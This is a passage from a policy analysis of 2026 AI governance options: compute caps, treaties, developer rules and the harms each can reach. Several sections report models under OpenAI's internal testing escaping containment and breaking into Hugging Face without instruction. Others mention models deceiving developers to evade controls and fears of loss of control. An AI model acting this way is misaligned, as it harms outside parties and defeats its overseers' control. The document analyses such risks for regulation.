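| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ban above 10²⁰ |

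The entry for Al Ramiah's group is less firm than it looks, because the group gives 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of a threshold that regulatory proposals cite, above which a training run would attract closer scrutiny.

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit repeating the training runs behind DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), although people could keep using both models. A cap of 10²⁵ would allow runs twice as large as gpt-oss-120B's, and a cap of 10²⁷ would allow runs 200 times as large. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the lowest cap in under three hours, the middle one in 28 hours and the highest in 117 days.

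The compute used to train leading models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, according to Al Ramiah and her colleagues, or about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, developers would cross the gap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ in roughly four and a half years. Few companies publish how much compute they use to train their best models, so it is uncertain how much of the work under way in late 2026 even the highest cap would stop.

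The speed limits also matter more than they first appear to. The one in *A Narrow Path* corresponds to about 10,100 H100s and Aguirre's to about 101,000. A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the most it could use is

10¹⁹ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP under *A Narrow Path*

10²⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP under Aguirre's limits.

Both proposals set the same nominal cap, but in practice the first would limit a run of that length to less than a tenth of the cap unless the developer could spread the work over several sites.

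A lower cap leaves more margin in case algorithms improve or the estimate of where danger begins is wrong. But it disrupts more of the industry, because it forbids things that companies already do, and it requires inspectors to find smaller clusters, which are harder to spot. None of the four figures comes from a measurement of where danger begins, because nobody has made one. Al Ramiah and her colleagues would have an expert panel revise the cap regularly. The panel would have grounds to lower it when a model matched earlier models on a broad set of tests with less compute.

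### Duties that begin when enough states have joined

A country that capped its own training while its rivals carried on would put itself at a disadvantage and gain little safety. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour propose, on behalf of ControlAI, an agreement whose provisions take effect only once a critical mass of governments has joined, so that none has to take what they call a "leap of faith". If the agreement required ten states, including the United States and China, the first nine to sign could go on training as before until the tenth signed, when the duties would bind all ten.

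They apply this to compute and other resources that have many uses besides superintelligence, and for the same reason they oppose a halt to data-centre building in the United States alone. They would welcome a country banning superintelligence itself without waiting for others, since they think superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, likewise recommends that Britain ban superintelligence at home first and then assemble a coalition.

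It is difficult to choose which states must join before a compute agreement takes effect. The estimates by Scher and his colleagues imply that an agreement without both the United States and China would gain very little time. It would also need the places that make the chips and the machines used to make them, above all Taiwan and the Netherlands. Taiwan's disputed status makes it awkward for it to sign in the ordinary way, so Scher and his colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But each additional state whose membership is required could delay the agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and some have not.

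Conditional entry also protects a country only from having to go first. Because partners could still cheat later, Leahy and Alfour combine it with mutual inspection and escalating penalties.

The draft by Scher and his colleagues sets no number of ratifications, but they sketch one possible gradual route. The American and Chinese leaders would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The two governments would then notify each other before major training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems. They would negotiate the caps and test ways to verify them only after that. This would build trust before either country had to accept limits, but training runs would keep growing in the meantime.

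### The objection from arms-control history

Scher and his colleagues support nearly every article with a precedent from arms control. But Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Their list of treaties goes back to the mid-nineteenth century.

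They address the apparent counterexamples. The major powers did renounce germ weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention, but they already had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought germ weapons would add only a "negligible" deterrent. The convention has no provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned the deployment of nuclear weapons in space but not their development, at a time when the superpowers had largely given up on the idea. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they began to look viable.

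Emery-Xu and his colleagues do not think this is chance. A small country can rely on a stronger ally for protection when it gives up a weapon, but a great power cannot. Inspections also threaten security, especially where AI overlaps with cyber weapons. Inspectors can count shells without making them less effective, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once an opponent knows about it.

Most of the precedents that Scher and his colleagues cite fit this pattern. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and left both superpowers with their arsenals. A 1987 treaty abolished their intermediate-range missiles, but both kept longer-range ones. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closer to an exception because the naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of capital ships, but it limited the size of fleets and let every signatory keep one. A compute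 cap would also leave each side the AI it already had, including its military AI, but unlike the naval treaty, it would ask both sides to give up the next generation altogether.

Miotti answers that superintelligence does not belong in this category, because states hold on to weapons they can use, and no state has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. The Biological Weapons Convention supports him more than Emery-Xu and his colleagues allow, since germ weapons had low military value partly because they could harm the side that used them. But his argument will persuade only leaders who already believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. Scher and his colleagues themselves write that anyone who built a controllable superintelligence might gain unrivalled military power. A president who trusted his engineers to control it would face the same temptation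 that has defeated such limits before.

Miotti also observes that many people once thought nuclear non-proliferation hopeless, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. This reply is weaker, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs. Emery-Xu and his colleagues regard that kind of bargain as the only multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent. A similar bargain on AI would let a few countries keep building more powerful systems while stopping everyone else, which would not prevent a superintelligence from escaping their control.

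They conclude that it is too early to tell whether non-proliferation, verified limits or an international monopoly would be most feasible. Under a monopoly, a single body would control the most advanced AI. This would require less intrusive monitoring but erode national sovereignty. American officials proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in a 1940s report, arguing that inspection alone could not provide security, but the plan failed.

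### Whether any government supports a cap

Legislators have moved further than governments. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported in September that bills to ban superintelligence were pending in the United States and Britain. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The British bill, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September with cross-party support, would also require the government to champion an international ban. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* cites these bills as signs of momentum, together with an open letter signed by former American officials and Vice President Vance's remark that AI companies should stop if they were "building Frankenstein". None of these commits a government to a limit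 on compute.

World leaders at the United Nations in September called for pacing, coordination and capacity-building. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed the call and asked for practical solutions. Pacing means slowing AI development, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also called for it. More than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies have signed a statement urging the American government to develop, with other countries, the means to slow AI if necessary. Miotti objects that a slower route to superintelligence does not reduce the danger of reaching it. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act before another warning incident.

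President Trump has shown no interest in a cap. In mid-September he wrote that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trager, one of the three scholars who raised the historical objection, wrote in December that there was little hope for now that the United States and China would agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He thinks each country believes it must outpace the other. For the near term, he proposes an international body that would set standards for AI, modelled on the boards that oversee global finance.

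## The case for national rules on developers with limited coordination abroad

Some people see the main danger in how a handful of companies build, test and guard their most capable models. They want governments to regulate those companies rather than restrict how AI is used or limit training compute. A government can do that without waiting for a treaty. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the legal case. Ball later advised the White House on AI, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a similar political programme in two essays since September 2026.

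### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan draw their main lesson from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. No research showed that models above that size were especially dangerous, and most supporters treated the figure as a rough way to cover the next generation of models. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models by using more post-training and more compute for each answer. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

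A threshold is also hard to define. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the main training run and then post-trains the model. Industry observers in 2025 put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent of the total. At 15 per cent, the total is

9 × 10²⁵ ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP

so the model is over the line if the law counts post-training and under it if the law does not. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count failed runs, the compute that generates artificial training data, and the running of a model that keeps learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think all these questions have answers, but each American state might choose different ones, and companies would have a reason to plan their runs to stay just below the line.

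Lawmakers could instead apply the rules only once a company finds that its model has dangerous abilities, but that would give companies a reason not to look for them.

Some risks do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each too small for a compute threshold to cover. The break-in at Hugging Face, a year after Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, fits this part of their argument. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the American law firm Holland & Knight, about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a later New York Times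 report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. Neither a compute threshold nor a restriction on use would address managers ignoring such warnings.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticize restrictions on use. A model that deceives people acquires that tendency in training, and its users, who may be its victims, can seldom detect it. Broad rules on use can also cost more than rules on developers because they bind many more people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to a job or a service. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

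Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. American regulators approve each drug because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because bad management can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies resemble banks. Under their approach, a developer might regularly report any dangerous new behaviour in its systems, and nobody would need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

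Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to split their spending among subsidiaries, but courts already disregard such arrangements in banking and labour law, and with so few developers at the frontier the evasion would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to the other objection, that rules for the biggest spenders would miss most of the danger if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. Strict limits on using and possessing such models would threaten personal liberty, they write, and would probably fail without close cooperation between countries. They would instead spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, much as Kapoor and Narayanan would. Kapoor and Narayanan say publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, so this gap in the proposal may matter quite soon.

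Ball and Ramakrishnan make a modest claim. They call it exploratory, set aside narrow systems such as facial recognition, and accept some rules on models and uses. They do not choose which duties developers should have. These could range from publishing safety information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

### Compute thresholds that trigger duties

Existing laws mix the two approaches. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can change the threshold. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers developers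 of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a combined test for federal law that Anthropic proposed in June 2026.

| Rule | Developers covered | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, testing, incident reports, security |
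| California's SB 53 | Training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety disclosures, incident reports, a published safety framework for the largest |
| Anthropic's proposal | Training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year on AI research | Outside evaluation, a risk report every six months, government power to block a model |
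| Ball and Ramakrishnan | $1 billion a year on AI research, whatever the size of the model | Left open |

None of these makes a large training run illegal. The draft compute treaty would forbid anyone to repeat the run behind gpt-oss-120B, but that run's compute falls below both the European and the Californian thresholds. A badly chosen threshold also does less harm when it triggers a duty than when it triggers a ban. If the threshold is too low, a harmless developer has to file reports, whereas under a cap it has to abandon the project.

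Compute thresholds still become outdated. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would pass even the Californian threshold in under twelve days. If the compute behind leading models keeps growing about 4.5-fold a year, a training run that only the leading developers can afford today will be a tenth the size of theirs in about eighteen months. A revenue or spending test keeps the law from reaching ordinary firms as compute grows, but it does not address small models with dangerous abilities. The two laws also define training compute differently, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning about definitions. The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, while California's definition mentions later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not artificial data.

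### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets that nobody had given them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him because researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

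He starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with nearly an employee's access, as some bank supervisors do. They would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek whatever agreements with authoritarian governments they could verify.

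Coordination among the companies could violate American competition law. Holland & Knight describe one possible arrangement, in which a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer went further. Amodei also suggested that companies might jointly limit training compute. But courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever the motive, so the companies would need the government's help. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the industry's request for an exemption from competition law as a ruse. A law that imposed the same limits on each company separately would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

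Amodei turned to legislation in his November essay. Its five principles, as reported by Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They would disclose serious incidents.
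2. **Testing and audits.** A government agency or a licensed outsider would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Authorities could stop a release, a training run or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve its next ones, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
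5. **Pacing.** Authorities could block a model that passed a set level of ability without a matching improvement in safety.

The speed limit targets full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks models cannot do this yet but may soon. The wait would give human researchers time to study each model before it shapes the next.

He now prefers to pace AI development by models' levels of ability rather than by caps on compute, though he doesn't specify the levels. Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning applies here, since a company that finds a dangerous ability in its model may lose the right to continue training it. Embedded evaluators are a partial answer, because they could look for dangerous abilities that the company would rather not find.

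Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they obeyed the regulations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed leaving child safety and consumer protection to the states. So state restrictions on chatbots or deepfakes could continue alongside federal rules on developers.

### Why he rejects a pause

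In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose great benefits, and he believes that careful companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the fear of authoritarian states is an argument only against a pause that excludes China. He wants Dario Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant party. Supporters of a compute treaty propose exactly that, so Amodei's objection mostly doesn't apply to their proposal. Amodei is also confident that companies can build advanced AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation for this in Amodei's essay. A halt would sacrifice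 a great deal for little gain if Amodei is right, but a slower approach would only postpone the danger if he is wrong.

Anthropic has so far taken smaller steps than it wants the law to require. It postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes how far this falls short of the 60 to 90 days he recommends. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same complaint more sharply. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of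 Claude to reach a critical level. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, six waits would add

6 × 14 = 84 days under Anthropic's own rule

6 × 60 to 6 × 90 = 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

The law would therefore gain roughly the year or more that Amodei asked for in September, while the voluntary rule would gain less than three months.

Amodei's commercial position makes many people doubt his motives. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering ever, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei in September that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observed that Amodei's company was winning. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that heavy rules would crush newcomers and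 protect incumbents. It also notes that METR had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

The thresholds Anthropic proposes would spare most start-ups, which weakens the complaint about newcomers. But a slowdown that binds everyone also tends to preserve companies' current ranking, and Anthropic is near the top. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm the sacrifices it describes. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original date of the postponed training run, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October. The article still concludes that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

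### What Washington has imposed and what it has only agreed

The American government has already used the law to stop a developer. For 18 days in June 2026, government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make the company withdraw them, and they returned on 1 July. An executive order that June had asked companies to give the government early access to their top models and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

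The episode weakens the claim that a government needs a treaty or a new statute before it can act. President Trump made a similar point in September, when he rejected calls for new rules and wrote that Washington already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. But export controls are a crude way to supervise a developer. Amodei's proposal would also let the government block a model, but under a set procedure and after required tests, so a company could know beforehand what it had to prove.

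Trump's main response to the summer's incidents was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full. Internal controls are meant to monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team would check that the controls work, an outside auditor would check them independently, and an independent board committee would oversee everyone and make sure the company fixes any problems.

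*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can decide how strict its own examination is. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did the head of the chip designer AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The four layers also leave out the central idea of Amodei's essays, which is to slow development.

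Critics object that such promises bind nobody. Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* considers the safeguards sensible but expects no company to slow down until failures cost more than racing ahead earns. Defenders reply that the accord is a beginning. Its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Amodei called it only "a start" when he signed. Voluntary measures can also show legislators what is practical. Embedded evaluators, for example, began as one company's offer, and OpenAI later made a similar commitment.

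California's SB 53 gives developers' promises some force by letting the attorney general sue a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. But a company can respond by promising less in that framework. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law, alongside its own safety policy. He also reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei concedes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

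### Coordination that stops short of a treaty

The United States and China have little coordination on AI beyond a means of communication. In his November essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which he links to the Chinese state visit that Trump hosted in September. A hotline lets one side warn the other after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't limit either side's AI development. Amodei wants to go further with China on safety while still restricting its access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry rejected the restrictions and called for cooperation, and the state-backed Global Times accused him of a Cold War mentality. Export controls slow China, but he also needs its consent to go further on safety, and he has not shown how to get that consent without easing the controls.

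Trager models his proposed standards body mainly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop money laundering, rather than inspecting banks itself, and lists the countries that fail. Banks then examine business with those countries more closely or avoid it, since a mistake can cost billions in fines. The organisation has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

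An AI body could work in much the same way. Its members might agree to prohibit the release of models that pose serious biological risks, to require outside testing, and to allow self-improving AI only under close supervision and with a way to stop it. Each country would write the standards into its own law and regulate its own companies, and the body would certify the countries that did so. Members could refuse to import AI services from poorly regulated countries or to sell them chips, cloud computing or the machines for making chips. Trager's threat is a strong one because so few countries supply these things. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, for example, and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

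Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) described an earlier version, in which a country would have to adopt the trade restrictions itself to be certified. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also argues for the financial model over the nuclear one, because states built nuclear weapons at identifiable sites, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. Trager thinks governments could create the body within months.

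Anyone can read American law to check whether it requires companies to report incidents, so this check would not require inspections. The White House accord would not count in the United States' favor under this test, because it is not a law. Reading the law does not show whether companies obey it, so Trager suggests collecting data from the firms that supply computing power. Penalizing the body's two most important members, the United States and China, would be harder. Exclusion from the chip trade would badly hurt a small country, but the United States designs most of the chips and China already faces restrictions on buying them. Trager expects both to join if their trading partners do.

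Britain may offer an early test. Prime Minister Andy Burnham takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, this month and wants its leaders to agree on common AI standards in Manchester next November, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. He would need the United States and China to agree, and officials expect him to begin with private talks.

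## Which harms each instrument can reach

Governments can deal with many AI harms on their own, although Burnham's plan assumes that they need to act together. If a man in Leeds makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague, a British court can punish him without help from Washington or Beijing. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis et al., 2024) gives four reasons for states to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies that move to wherever the rules are weakest, large differences in governments' ability to regulate, and the need for compatible rules. The first two matter most for the choice of instrument. A restriction on use also depends on the law being able to punish the user.

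The table applies these considerations to six harms. Several of the answers are open to argument.

| Harm | Is there a user to punish? | Does the harm cross borders? | Can one state stop it alone? | Instrument that reaches it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes, whoever makes the image | Sometimes, when the service is abroad | Mostly | Use restriction |
| Biased hiring tools | Yes, the employer | Rarely | Yes | Use restriction |
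| Job loss | Yes, but the employer acts lawfully | Partly, through trade | Partly | None directly |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Yes, but often hidden or abroad | Often | No | Developer rules, in part |
| AI acting against its developer's wishes during testing | No | Sometimes | Only if the developer is on its territory | Developer rules |
| Loss of control to superintelligence | No | Yes | No, though it may slow others | International compute limit |

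### Harms with a user

Biased hiring is the clearest case for national law. The employer and the applicant are usually in the same country, and no foreign government has to agree. It is harder to decide what the law should require. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have found at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. If the men and women who apply for a job differ in experience, for example, a tool that shortlists them at equal rates will usually make mistakes about them at different rates. A legislature has to choose between such definitions, and neither a treaty nor a compute cap would make the choice easier. Banning the tools would return the decision to human recruiters, who have their own biases.

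Sexual deepfakes are a little harder for national restrictions to reach because the service may be abroad. Lancieri and colleagues, in *AI regulation*, describe a simple model in which a government restricts what companies do locally, and the companies either comply or try to escape the rule from another country. The government can tolerate some evasion or extend its rule across borders. It can tolerate some with deepfakes because the damage depends on how many people make them. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to remove these images once notified, which helps even when the person who made the image is out of reach.

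Employers who replace staff with software are also AI users, but replacing staff is legal. Legislatures have so far protected only small groups. Tennessee extended performers' rights over their own voices to cover AI imitations, while most states have at most set up advisory groups. A state that broadly banned automation would leave its firms competing with automated foreign firms. A compute cap would delay more capable models, but employers could still replace people with existing ones. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the models that displaced the most workers might also produce the most wealth, so a government might prefer to share the gains. Taxes, benefits and retraining would share them more directly than any rule on AI, although retraining is hard to plan when nobody knows which jobs will go next.

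Each instrument reaches part of the cyberattack problem. Breaking into computers is already a crime, so a new restriction on using AI for it would add little, and many attackers work from countries that won't extradite them. Developers cannot simply remove this ability from their models, because defenders need it to find flaws before attackers do. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the attack on his company by calling for broad access to AI "for every defender, everywhere".

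Rules on developers can require the leading companies to refuse hacking requests and check their customers. They do much less about open-weight models, which are a few months behind. A compute cap would hold back the next generation of models for both attackers and defenders but leave current models in use.

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is worth more when harm is fast or irreversible, because a later remedy helps little. An attack on a power grid leaves hardly any time to respond, whereas a regulator can correct a biased lending system as evidence accumulates. But waiting for evidence leaves victims to bear the loss first and then go to court to recover it. The principle favours acting early on cyberattacks, though none of the instruments does so completely.

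### Harm before release

Most restrictions on use are based on the assumption that a model reaches a user before it does any damage. The breach at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing models internally, in what OpenAI (2026) called a "model evaluation", and nobody had told the models to attack another company.

The researchers were using the models lawfully, so a ban on harmful uses would hardly have applied to them. Laws against hacking generally require a person who meant to break in. Rules that apply only once a product goes on sale come too late. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though it does not exempt tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and lawyers were unsure how these rules apply to a model that escapes from a closed test. The Commission told MLex that internal use might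 count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped write the nudification ban, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the risk begins when the technology exists, whether or not the public can use it.

Companies also tend to use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, found that governance of this internal use appeared to be absent. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect internal models to be more capable than public ones and often to run with fewer safeguards. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face breach to a new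 aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky uses that happen out of public view.

Defenders of use restrictions can reply that the incident did have a user, OpenAI. Under a16z's argument that whoever does the harm is liable whatever the tool, OpenAI should answer for what its tests did to Hugging Face. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) similarly thinks the evidence points to an ordinary firm that cut corners by disabling its own safeguards and containing the test badly. She would require incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards for internal tests, and liability to outsiders. People can support all of these without believing that AI is about to go rogue.

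Klonick also criticises the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress unveiled the day after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build a way to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. She thinks a kill switch addresses the problem as OpenAI described it, a machine too powerful to contain, but does nothing about a careless company. She also warns that a badly chosen rule is hard to remove later.

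Her account fits this incident well, but most of her remedies are rules for developers. An audit of how a company tests unreleased models regulates development, which a16z wants the law to leave alone. Liability is closer to the original position. Ramakrishnan (2026), the law professor who proposed spending-based regulation with Ball, calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because society depends on developers to discover the risks. Liability can give developers a reason not to look for those risks, as can a rule triggered by dangerous abilities.

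Existing developer rules cover only some such cases. California, New York and Illinois all require the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, in the most demanding case more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the behaviour demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach qualifies. They point out that a company often cannot know whether an incident meets such a test until someone has investigated it, and that the purpose of a report is to obtain this information.

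OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office but, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to "property", which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission reads the duty as also covering serious cybersecurity breaches, but its reading does not bind the courts. Legislators could fix these drafting faults. LawAI proposes that California require a report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed.

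A compute cap deals with the problem by preventing some models from being trained. The draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would almost certainly have ruled out OpenAI's internal model, since the company's smaller gpt-oss-120B used five times that much. LawAI could not establish whether the internal model passed even California's threshold of 10²⁶, so a cap of 10²⁷ might well have allowed it. Any protection would then have come from licence conditions.

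### Why one state cannot prevent loss of control

Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the definition of loss of control in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*: AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Those who fear superintelligence expect it to cause damage worldwide. A state could forbid its own companies to build such a system and still be harmed by one built elsewhere.

A limit on hardware in a single country is even easier to get round, even for companies that stay there. Leahy and Alfour observe that American companies prevented from building data centres could spend the money on better algorithms and run them in their existing ones. They cite an estimate that GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models, cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent would now cost about $73, a nearly 600-fold reduction that would let a company do far more with the same chips. Chinese companies,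 including Alibaba, are also openly pursuing superintelligence.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues, by contrast, that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to gain from less capable American models. Leahy and Alfour themselves complain that Chinese developers have used public access to American models to make versions nearly as strong. A unilateral slowdown might therefore delay China for longer than the size of its own effort suggests, but it could not prevent China from reaching the same point later.

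### Two states deciding whether to stop

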